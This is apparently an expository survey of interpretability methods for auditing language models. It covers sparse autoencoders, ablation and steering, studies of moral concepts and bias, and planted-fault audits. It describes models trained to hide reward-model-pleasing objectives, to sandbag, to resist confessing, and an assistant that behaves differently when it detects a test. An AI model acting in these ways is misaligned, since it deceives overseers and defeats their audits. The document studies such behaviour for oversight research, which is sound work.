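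ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the lists $b_e$ and $b_d$ to make the following quantity small:

$$L = \underbrace{\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\lambda \sum_i f_i}_{\text{sparsity}}.$$

The reconstruction term penalises the autoencoder for losing information. The sparsity term penalises it for using many features at once, so that most features are zero on any given text. The inspector also keeps each feature's direction in $W_d$ at length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the sparsity penalty by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions to compensate. The inspector then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and gives it a name, such as "misleading a customer". Barez and colleagues report that researchers have extracted millions of features from large models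 this way. Researchers often use another language model to suggest the names, and *natural language autoencoders* encode the activations directly as sentences.

The sparsity penalty distorts the measured strength of concepts. If a concept has strength $s$ and overlaps with no others, the autoencoder chooses the measured strength $f$ that minimises $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a concept of strength 1 is measured as 0.9, and one of strength 0.08 is measured as zero. An inspector could therefore miss a weak signal that still affects the model's answer.

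Barez and colleagues list further faults, including features that never become active, duplicated features, and features that change when the inspector retrains the autoencoder from different random numbers. A concept can also split into several narrower features. An auditor monitoring a feature that represents misleading customers might then miss a lie about a guarantee, because a narrower feature for guarantees would activate instead.

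If models A and B have the same activations, an autoencoder trained on either could produce the same two features. The auditor would then have a better list of what the models represent, but still wouldn't know which item on it affects the refusal.

### Ablation, patching and steering

To find out what a model uses, an inspector runs it on a request, changes part of its activations midway, lets it finish, and compares the answer with the original one. There are three common ways to change the activations along a direction $\phi$ of length 1:

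- *Ablation* removes the concept: $h' = h - (\phi^\top h)\,\phi$.
- *Patching* replaces its strength with the strength recorded on another request, $h_2$: $h' = h - (\phi^\top h)\,\phi + (\phi^\top h_2)\,\phi$.
- *Steering* adds a chosen amount $\alpha$ of the concept: $h' = h + \alpha\phi$.

Inspectors also ablate or patch whole components, such as a neuron or a layer, to find out which of them matter.

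In the example, A refuses when the first activation is above 0.5, and B refuses when the second is. Both refuse the salesman's original request, but removing each concept in turn distinguishes them.

| Original request | Activations | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (1, 1) | refuses | refuses |
| "Customer misled" removed | (0, 1) | helps | refuses |
| "Familiar wording" removed | (1, 0) | refuses | helps |

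Patching gives the same result. If the inspector copies in the first activation from a request where the guarantee covers water damage, A helps and B still refuses. Steering the harmless request in new words, by adding 1 to the first activation, makes A refuse, while B still helps.

If the direction is wrong, a causal experiment that intervenes on it can reinforce the inspector's mistake instead of correcting it. An inspector who used the badly chosen examples would ablate the mixed direction (1, 1), which turns the activations (1, 1) into (0, 0). Both assistants would then help, and the inspector would wrongly conclude that B's refusal had depended on the harm to the customer.

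Ablation can also miss a real cause. Suppose another assistant refuses if *either* activation is above 0.5. On the original request, removing either concept alone leaves the other in place, so the assistant still refuses and neither concept appears to matter. The inspector has to remove both at once to see the effect. A real network has thousands of components, which is too many to test every combination.

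Large changes can cause a different problem by putting the network into a state that no real input would produce. A refusal might then disappear because the model has stopped working properly. An inspector can check for this by making an equally large change in a random direction and testing the model on unrelated tasks. Patching reduces the risk because it uses a value that the network itself produced, though combining that value with the other activations may still create an unnatural state. Barez and colleagues stress that showing that an intervention changes behaviour is much weaker than identifying the mechanism behind that behaviour.

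A behavioural auditor could have separated A from B just as easily by rewording the request. The interventions are more useful for examining C. Suppose C has an activation for "looks like a test" and refuses only when this and "customer misled" are both 1. If the inspector sets the test activation to 0 during an obvious test, C writes the misleading message while A still refuses. The inspector doesn't need to build a convincing imitation of ordinary shop work or know which clues C uses to recognise a test.

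If the inspector removes only part of the signal, however, C still refuses and looks like A, just as it does when a disguise fails. But here the inspector can check the removal by training a new probe on the altered activations. If the probe can still separate tests from ordinary requests, the removal was incomplete. If it can't, the information may remain in a form a simple probe can't read, so the check reduces the risk of mistaking C for A but doesn't eliminate it.

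### One sum, two methods

A, B and C all differ in conduct on some input. Researchers can study networks that give the same answers as each other on every input by using small networks that do arithmetic, because they can test every input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add *modulo* 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58, so there are only $59 \times 59 = 3{,}481$ possible sums. They found networks that got the sums right by what looked like two different methods, which they called the *clock* and the *pizza*.

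On an ordinary clock face, which counts modulo 12, 7 + 8 = 3. Both methods place the numbers on a circle, 30° apart, so that 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Each number becomes a pair of coordinates:

$$E_7 = (\cos 210°, \sin 210°) \approx (-0.87, -0.50), \qquad E_8 = (\cos 240°, \sin 240°) \approx (-0.50, -0.87).$$

The clock method adds the angles by multiplying coordinates, using the school formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum:

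$$\cos 450° \approx (-0.87)(-0.50) - (-0.50)(-0.87) = 0,$$
$$\sin 450° \approx (-0.50)(-0.50) + (-0.87)(-0.87) \approx 1.$$

The point (0, 1) lies at 90°, which is the position of 3.

The pizza method takes the average of the two points, (−0.68, −0.68), which lies inside the circle at 225°, halfway between 7 and 8. This angle is half of 450°, so the network has to double it. It can do so without multiplying the inputs, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. For the first coordinate, this gives 0.68 − 0.68 = 0. A similar subtraction with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.97 for the second coordinate. The result, (0, 0.97), also points to 3. The name comes from dividing the disc into slices. All pairs that add up to the same number have their averages on one line through the centre, and so in the same pair of opposite slices.

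Both networks give every candidate answer $c$ a score and choose the highest. On the clock face, the scores for $a + b$ are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(30°(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \big|\cos\big(15°(a-b)\big)\big| \cos\big(30°(a+b-c)\big).$$

The pizza score has an extra factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

| Sum modulo 12 | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
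|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 = 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 + 11 = 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is the centre, every answer scores 0, and the pizza method fails. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite. The trained networks also used several circles with different spacings, so numbers nearly opposite on one circle could be closer together on another.

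### How the researchers told the methods apart

One of the measurements Zhong and colleagues used, *distance irrelevance*, is calculated from the output scores alone. It divides how much the scores for the right answers vary among sums with the same difference $a - b$ by how much they vary overall. In the pizza method, the difference largely determines the score, so the ratio should be low. It was 0.17 for one network and 0.85 for the other.

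Their second measurement, *gradient symmetricity*, needs access to the network's internals. It compares how an answer's score changes after a slight movement of the point for $a$ and after a slight movement of the point for $b$. Since the pizza method uses only the average of the two points, both movements have the same effect. The clock method multiplies the points' coordinates together, so the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. For 7 + 8, the two effects point 30° apart, and for 1 + 7 they point in opposite directions. The average similarity, on a scale where 100% is identical, was 99.37% for the first network and 33.36% for the second.

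The researchers then deleted all but one circle from the first network's stored numbers. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for certain differences between the two inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. With one circle left, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. When they kept three circles, the first network got 91.4% of the sums right and the second got them all.

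Whether the two networks behave identically on all inputs depends on what counts as behaviour. An auditor who saw only their answers could not tell them apart with any number of sums, but one who also saw the scores, or the probabilities derived from them, could do so without looking inside the networks. Finer behavioural data can therefore sometimes replace inspection, but someone first has to suspect that the difference between the inputs matters.

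The two methods also don't account for every network. Zhong and colleagues found hybrids, and only 34% of their one-layer networks passed a strict test for storing the numbers in circles. Some others used lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across seven studies of modular addition, so how common circles are may depend on how the networks are built and how strict the test is.

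### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They argue that both are versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets someone solve a problem modulo 12 by solving it modulo 3 and modulo 4. For example, 7 + 8 leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3, so the answer modulo 12 must be 0, 3, 6 or 9. It leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, so the answer must also be 3, 7 or 11. The answer is therefore 3, the only number on both lists.

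Since 59 is prime, the networks can't use these exact lists. McCracken and colleagues find that each group of neurons instead favours a set of neighbouring candidates on its circle, and that the groups jointly favour the right answer. They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that run the same search procedure but store their data differently.

A few months later, several of the same researchers claimed in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the networks also have equivalent internal geometry. They downloaded the original clock network and looked at groups of neurons together. In the group they display, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the same disc as in the pizza network. They also proved that the clock's arrangement cannot occur at that stage if each neuron responds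 to the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$, and the alignment of the waves meets certain conditions. They trained hundreds of networks and report that the alignment conditions nearly always hold.

Their own measurements still show some difference between the two designs. Neither gradient symmetricity nor distance irrelevance always separated the designs when they recalculated them, but both showed statistically significant differences, and they label the difference in gradient symmetricity "very strong" in their table. They also found that a few neurons in the supposed clock networks respond to a wave in $a + b$, which is what the clock method would produce. The original claim of two wholly separate algorithms now looks too strong, but the networks do differ internally.

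Part of the dispute is about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include, which an auditor also has to decide. If two assistants both refuse because the customer would be misled, but compute this differently, an ethical audit could reasonably treat them as the same. A and B, however, differ at a level of detail that matters to the audit, because B's refusal doesn't depend on the customer at all.

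### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs match but whose internal organisation visibly differs. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's position and distance from the centre and returning its colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every pixel, whereas nobody could record a language model's output for every possible input. Researchers can also plot each neuron's activity across the pixels to see how the network builds up the image.

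One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, from 15 at a time, as parents of the next generation. The networks started small and gradually grew, and this one eventually drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network of the same design, gave it new random weights and trained it conventionally, by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error in each pixel. It learned to draw what they describe as effectively the same skull.

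In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the conventionally trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the final output. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*, in which the network handles one regularity through several separate pieces that interfere with things that should be independent.

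The researchers made the difference visible by changing one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights altered the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, and the result still looked like a skull. In the other network, changing a single weight distorted the image without any recognisable pattern and almost always broke the symmetry. The researchers displayed selected examples but published all the results. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general situation as two representations that are equivalent under observation but differ under intervention.

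Pictures of single neurons could make the second network look like a jumble even if it is just as orderly, because its concepts may lie along directions that cut across many neurons. Kumar and colleagues also looked at other directions in the activations and changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the network. The Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways and the other did not, which makes this explanation less likely, at least for these networks.

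An honest assistant could be organised in either way. It might represent "the customer would be misled" once and use it for every product, or have a separate rule for each. Both versions could pass the same tests, but if the rules are separate, an update might damage one and leave the others intact. However, changing a single weight is much cruder than fine-tuning, which adjusts many weights together to improve the output, so the skulls don't show how an ordinary update would affect even these two networks.

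Kumar and colleagues establish less about language models. The conventional network learned a single picture, whereas a language model sees many examples of the same regularity, and they accept that this might lead it to a more unified solution. Their evidence from language models consists largely of inconsistent answers. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as ten animals every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but the researchers point out that one cannot tell from its correct answers whether it had learned one general method of counting or only covered more cases.

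GPT-3's error is also one that a behavioural test can catch, unlike the disorder inside a network that draws a perfect skull. An inspector looking for hidden disorder in a language model would have neither a complete picture of its behaviour nor a well-organised model with the same behaviour for comparison. If the activations looked disorganised, the model might really be fractured, or the inspector might not yet have found the right way to read them.

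## Studies of moral processing inside language models

Researchers who look for moral concepts inside a language model first need a list of them. Several have taken theirs from *Moral Foundations Theory*, which holds that human moral judgement draws on a few partly separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (roughly, purity). Some versions add liberty. Psychologists dispute the theory, and some think all of these concerns reduce to perceived harm, but it gives researchers specific concepts to search for.

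### Directions for five moral concerns

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They used seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each as both a *base* model, which has only learned to continue text, and the assistant its developer made from it.

For each concern, the researchers collected just over 200 one-sentence scenarios. A language model wrote most of them in the style of a published set, and people checked them. As a control, the researchers used a further 216 scenarios describing breaches of social convention that aren't moral wrongs. Without this control, a direction might reflect only odd behaviour. Each concern's direction was the difference of means between its scenarios and the control scenarios.

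The researchers then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. At the best layer, posts about a concern scored higher than the control posts in all 35 combinations of base model and concern, but the separation was weak. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best base model, a randomly chosen post about a concern scored higher than a randomly chosen control post 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a useless direction. For loyalty, the median across the base models was 56%. The separation may be weak partly because short invented scenarios are quite unlike real posts.

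Yu and colleagues conclude that models divide morality into several distinct dimensions, but their measurements of the distances between moral concerns only partly support this. Loyalty and authority lay close together in all 14 models, so an auditor who monitored the loyalty direction would largely be monitoring authority too. Moral Foundations Theory groups fairness with care, but in 12 of the 14 models fairness was closer to authority than to care.

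### Steering the answers to a questionnaire

Directions that separate texts might not affect what a model writes, so Yu and colleagues also steered the models with them. They gave each model items from a standard moral questionnaire, added a multiple of one direction to the activations at the end of the prompt, and recorded the model's average rating on a scale from 1 to 5. The amount added ranged from −20% to +20% of the usual size of the activations at the layer being steered.

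In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the rating for the steered concern rose almost linearly with the amount added. The reported slope is 1.42 for the Llama-3.1-8B assistant and 0.41 for its base version. At full strength, the assistant's rating therefore changes by about $1.42 \times 0.20 \approx 0.28$ points. Steering had less effect on the Qwen assistants than on their base versions, so assistant training can strengthen or weaken the link between these directions and a model's stated views.

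The researchers used a test of general knowledge to check that steering hadn't damaged the models. Across the 11 models, accuracy fell by at most 2.25 percentage points within the range they used. But steering could leave general knowledge intact and still raise the care score by making a model agree more strongly with any statement. Yu and colleagues found related shifts on a questionnaire about general values, whose scoring corrects for this tendency, and on a question about political views, which makes simple agreement a less likely explanation.

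The experiment supports the claim that these directions *can* influence a model's stated moral views. It doesn't establish that the model relies on them without steering, because adding something to a computation can change the result even if the computation doesn't normally depend on it. A change in questionnaire ratings also doesn't show a change in conduct. In the phone shop, steering assistant B towards care might well raise its rating for "compassion matters" while it kept helping with every deception worded in an unfamiliar way.

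Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders on four of the models and picked out the ten features closest to each direction. Steering with these ten features together had a larger effect than steering with the original direction in 17 of 20 cases. According to descriptions written by another language model, some features near the care direction did concern care, such as those for physical suffering and emotional distress, but several near the authority direction concerned government regulation or national leaders. A feature that responds to mentions of prime ministers represents a topic, and a model could have it without any view on whether people should obey prime ministers.

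### Is the common element moral?

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied a narrower question with a stricter control. He trained probes on three base models from the OLMo family, one for each of six moral concerns, and compared the probes' six directions. A model would have a single detector for moral content if the directions were all the same, and six unrelated detectors if they had nothing in common.

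The *cosine* measures how similar two directions of length 1 are. It is $\cos(u, v) = u^\top v$, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. In the smallest model, the average cosine between the six directions was about 0.26, so they were distinct but partly aligned.

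That shared element could come from the method, since any six probes that contrast striking sentences with dull ones might have something in common. Reblitz-Richardson therefore built six non-moral probes the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic.

| Directions compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Six non-moral concepts, each contrasted with its own neutral twins | 0.013 |
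| Six moral concerns, each contrasted with its own neutral twins | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral concepts, all contrasted with one shared set of neutral sentences | 0.53 |

The first two rows suggest that the moral directions share something. The third row is a warning to auditors, because a careless choice of comparison sentences produced a "common element" twice as strong among concepts unrelated to morality. Even in the careful version, the shared element might be emotional force, since moral sentences tend to be emotional. Reblitz-Richardson names the control that would settle this, a set of emotional but non-moral sentences paired with neutral ones, and says that he did not run it.

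Reblitz-Richardson also recomputed the directions from 30 published scenarios that other researchers had written and validated. The two versions of each direction agreed only weakly, with positive cosines between 0.07 (authority) and 0.21 (liberty). He takes the agreement as evidence that the directions come from the model and not from his sentences, and attributes its weakness partly to the small number of scenarios. The result is less reassuring for an auditor, because the same simple method gave an average cosine of 0.41 between different concerns within his own dataset. On average, then, the direction for a concern such as care was more similar to the directions for other concerns in the same dataset than to the direction for care computed from the published scenarios.

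Another experiment used 300 dilemmas that set two concerns against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. For each pair of concerns, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to tell the dilemmas from neutral text and measured how much of the probe's direction lay in the plane of the two single-concern directions. About 12% did, compared with 4% for planes made from unrelated concerns. He infers from the remaining 88% that the model represents moral tension itself. But much of that 88% may reflect narrative style, because the dilemmas were short stories and the other sentences were plain statements, and the dilemma directions stopped forming a separate group when he looked only at the part they shared with the six concerns.

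Besides reading directions from the activations, Reblitz-Richardson removed and added them in the largest of the three models. Removing the direction for a concern disturbed the model's continuations of text about that concern, and adding it shifted them, with larger additions causing larger shifts. He calls these checks "preliminary, uncontrolled". Without a comparison with random directions, it is unclear whether removing *care* has a different effect from removing any other direction. The largest effects also came from additions large enough to push the activations outside their normal range.

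Both studies found moral distinctions in base models, before any developer had trained them to refuse anything. Reblitz-Richardson followed one model through 37 stages of early training and found that the shared element appeared within the first few thousand steps. Models seem to acquire moral concepts as they learn to predict human text, so an auditor should expect to find these concepts in A, B and C.

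### Trains, medicine and mathematics

An inspector can also give a model a moral problem and list what becomes active inside it. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* did this with 54 prompts: 17 classic dilemmas and questions about policy or ethics, six role-playing scenarios, and 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing the death of one. It used Monitor, a tool from the research organisation Transluce that lists the neurons whose activation is extreme compared with their usual levels, each with a description written by a language model.

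The model answered the trolley prompts in fluent ethical language, with arguments about utility and the value of life, but the descriptions of its neurons were mostly about other subjects. For the standard version, the largest groups of related neurons concerned medical and scientific terms, railways, mathematics, law and the Bible, and the largest group with an ethical title ranked eighth. A sports group was among the ten largest for eight of the 17 prompts in the first set, none of which was about athletics. Across all 54 prompts, only about 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions containing an ethical term from the researchers' list.

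The first version of the paper, from June 2026, took this as evidence that a prompt's wording selects a subject area and that the moral conclusion follows from that selection. A later version presents the idea as a hypothesis to test and reports a result that is partly evidence against it. On the trolley prompts, about 20% of the ten highest-scoring neurons had ethical descriptions, four times the share in the whole list. This result depends heavily on one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people. Relabelling that neuron as non-ethical reduces the ratio from four to about two.

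Neither version can show that moral deliberation was absent, because the researchers changed nothing inside the model. The descriptions cover which texts activate a neuron, but not how the neuron affects the answer. Assistant A refuses the salesman's request because of one fact it represents internally, that the customer would be misled. To work this out, it needs a lot of other information, including what water damage is, what a guarantee covers and what the salesman wants said. An inspector who listed A's active neurons would mostly find ones related to phones, liquids and contracts. Counting them would make ethics look like a small part of the computation, even though the one ethical fact determines the outcome.

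Likewise, a human doctor deciding whether to tell a patient about a risky treatment thinks mainly about medicine, but we don't conclude from this that she isn't deliberating about what she owes the patient.

The list of ethical terms is both too broad and too narrow. It includes "safety" and "harm", so a group of neurons for emergency services counted as ethical. It doesn't include "death" or "killing", so a description that mentioned only those wouldn't count, even though death is central to trolley problems. A concept represented by a direction across many neurons, as in Yu and colleagues' work, might also not appear in any single neuron's description.

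The study can't show that deliberation was *present* either. Monitor combined activity on the prompt with activity on the model's own reply, so an ethics neuron may have ranked highly only because the model was writing the word "utilitarian". The study included no non-moral prompts for comparison. The analysed replies also came from different runs than the neuron lists, so nobody can match a verdict to the activity behind it. The design supports the limited claim that, in one small model, neurons with ethical descriptions are active on these prompts and rank higher for trolley problems than for the other prompts.

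One of the more interesting results came from the model's answers alone, without internal inspection. The model said it would do nothing when five wealthy people were on the main track and one homeless person was on the other, but it recommended pulling the lever when the groups swapped tracks. Each version ran only once, so the difference could be chance. An auditor could check by running each prompt a few hundred times.

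### A model small enough to trace

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a model specifically to inspect it. A two-layer transformer from February 2026 was trained on responses to the Moral Machine, a huge online experiment in which people chose whom a vehicle should spare. The victims varied in age, sex, social status and species. The network reached 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing between two outcomes.

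In a network this small, an inspector can alter each component in turn, and many pairs of components, which is infeasible in a model with billions of weights. Tracing the small network can show how a network turns facts about victims into a verdict, and it gives inspectors practice. Llama 3.1-8B may do the same thing quite differently, because it has 32 layers and learned from a large part of the written record, while the small network learned one kind of choice from one source. The accuracy figure also measures agreement with people's choices, so a network that had learned the public's prejudices perfectly would score very well.

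### Removing race and sex from hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed a model's internals and measured its decisions about which job applicants to interview. They gave language models CVs that differed in signs of the applicant's race or sex. The models included commercial ones (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and several with public weights.

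In earlier, simpler tests, telling language models not to discriminate had seemed enough to remove racial and gender bias from their hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer would supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the anti-bias instructions, interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. Every gap favoured Black over white applicants or women over men. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

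Realistic prompts exposed the bias, and the researchers then used internal tools to reduce it. They found directions for race and sex using a simple artificial dataset. While a model was reading an application, they replaced its activation along each direction with an average value, so that this value was the same for every applicant. They could do this only with the open models. The gaps in those models usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, with little loss of general ability.

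| | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Simple prompts with an anti-bias instruction | little or none |
| Realistic prompts with an anti-bias instruction | up to 12 points |
| Realistic prompts after the internal change | usually under 1 point, always under 2.5 |

The gap shrank when the researchers removed the information along those directions, which is good evidence that it contributed to the decisions. This doesn't explain why the models favoured the groups they did. A model might have learned to compensate for historical discrimination, or training against bias might have overcorrected. Both would depend on the applicant's race, so erasing that information would close the gap either way.

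A behavioural test revealed the discrimination once the prompts resembled real use. An auditor who had found the race direction first would have learned only that the model could infer race from a CV, which almost any capable model can do. The internal work was useful for correcting the discrimination, where a written instruction had failed.

### A warning before the behaviour changed?

OpenAI's study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that inspection can reveal a fault that behavioural tests still miss.

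Betley and colleagues had discovered *emergent misalignment* earlier in 2025. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The OpenAI researchers produced the same effect by training models on bad advice in a single subject, such as health or car repair. They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare each model's activations before and after training, looking for features that had become more active.

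The texts that most strongly activated one feature were largely quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from those of the misaligned models made such answers rarer. The feature also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones. Further training on a few hundred good examples removed most of the misalignment.

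The researchers mixed good and bad advice in different proportions to see how much bad data it took to cause broad misalignment. The share of bad examples required was between a quarter and three-quarters, depending on the subject. In some cases, the toxic persona feature was already more active with 5% bad examples, while the behavioural misalignment score was still zero.

The score of zero came from a fixed set of questions, which can easily miss rare behaviour. More questions, or questions about the subject in which the model had received bad advice, might also have revealed the problem. The feature may only have been a more efficient way to detect it. That would still be useful, because reading one feature on a few hundred prompts takes much less work than collecting enough answers to find a very rare bad one.

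The researchers also knew where to look, because they found the feature by comparing the original models with versions they already knew were misaligned. They learned what the feature meant from the models' behaviour before they could use it as a warning. An auditor with a single unfamiliar model, no earlier version of it and no list of suspicious features would be in a much weaker position. Planted-fault tests are a harder trial of the same tools because auditors don't know the fault in advance.

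A small rise in the feature might also be a false alarm. A model trained on data with 5% bad examples may learn a little about giving bad advice and never do anything worse. There are two reasons to treat the rise as a warning. Models trained on more bad data did become misaligned, and adding the feature can cause misaligned answers. No such evidence exists for most features that an auditor might find suspicious.

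### Moral concepts and ethical architecture

Evidence about a model's ethical architecture has to connect something inside the model to its behaviour. The studies vary widely in how far they do this.

| Study | Internal change | What the researchers measured | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation* | none | descriptions of active neurons | vocabulary and subject matter |
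| Reblitz-Richardson | none in the main results | angles between probe directions | presence of moral concepts |
| Yu and colleagues | added moral directions and features | questionnaire ratings | concepts that can affect stated views |
| Karvonen and Marks | removed race and sex directions | interview decisions | ethical architecture |
| OpenAI | added and subtracted a persona feature | malicious answers | ethical architecture |

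The two studies in the last rows concern sources of bad conduct: information that a hiring decision should have ignored, and a feature that produces malice. Neither found a consideration that makes a model behave well. Researchers could look for one by taking the moral directions that Yu and colleagues found and trying the kind of ablation that separates A from B, but they would need to measure refusals instead of ratings.

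## Audits of models with planted faults and of released models

When an inspector finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the tools are poor, because nobody knows what faults the model actually has. In a *planted-fault test*, researchers therefore train a model to have a particular fault, give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and count how often the auditors find it with each tool. The literature calls such a model a *model organism*, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

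### A model that panders to its grader

The best-known planted fault comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to give whatever answers it predicted a reward model (the network that scores answers during training) would score highly.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later reused this model and describe its training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others were not, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.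 The other five served as a check on whether it had learned a general aim or just 47 separate habits. Marks and colleagues found that the model acted on those five too, though it had seen them only in the documents, so it had learned a general aim.

Four teams then audited the model. The three with access to its weights and training data identified the hidden objective by using sparse autoencoders, questioning the model and searching the data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

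The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and later work suggests that the data mattered more than the weights. Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have served mainly as a way to search for training text that revealed the planted fault. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own trials, agents that could search only the early training data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. They did better than agents with access to all the data, which spent most of their time searching data from the later stages of training.

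An auditor who can get the training data should read it. But if a developer gives a model a bad aim by accident, the data is unlikely to include an article describing that aim.

Taylor and colleagues ran a different planted-fault test, in which the fault was *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. Black-box access wasn't enough to identify the models that sandbagged.

### Fourteen faults, thirteen sets of tools

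A single model with a planted fault can't show which auditing tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 faults. Some faults, such as flattery, show in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in certain settings. One assistant gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third withholds information from users who might harm animals, though not everybody would consider this a fault.

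The researchers planted each fault either by training the model on 3,000 conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or by training the model on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess by having them imitate evasive replies, and for half of them they also penalised confessions. Each of the 14 faults was therefore planted with four kinds of training, which produced 56 models.

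The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an extra tool. At the end it named ten possible faults, and it succeeded if another language model judged that at least one matched the real fault. The researchers repeated the audit 16 times for every target and configuration.

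The agent could therefore make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty, and every target had a planted fault. The scores measure how often an agent finds such a fault, but not how often it would report a fault in a model that has none.

Some of the tools change how the agent gets text out of the target. *Prefilling* forces the target to begin its reply with chosen words. *User sampling* makes it write the user's next message instead of its own. *Text completion* drops the conversation format and has the target continue a piece of text. In the *scaffolded* versions of these tools, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts, runs them all and returns the results to the agent. Another tool supplies transcripts from Petri, an automatic system that runs models through standard scenarios.

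The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders and two kinds of steering. They also included the *logit lens*, which turns a middle layer's activations into provisional predictions of the next word, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

| Added to ordinary chat | Planted fault found |
|---|---|
| nothing | 35.5% |
| prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
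| transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

No white-box tool beat the three scaffolded ones overall. How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| How the target learned the fault | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of the white-box tools |
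|---|---|---|
| from documents | imitation | 6.7 points better than chat alone |
| from conversations | imitation | less than 1 point either way |
| from documents | imitation and penalties | 3.5 points worse |
| from conversations | imitation and penalties | 3.8 points worse |

The agents found an average of 22.2% of the faults in the last row's targets, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues had no obvious reason to want this result, since several of them are researchers at Anthropic, which has invested heavily in interpretability.

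The success of text completion should be read with the same caution as that of the teams with training data. The scaffolded version found the fault in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents and whose training against confession used only imitation. Training had taught these models to produce documents about themselves, so when asked to continue a piece of text, they could produce such documents again and describe the fault in them. The gains were modest on models that had learned from conversations, and largely disappeared after the harsher training against confession.

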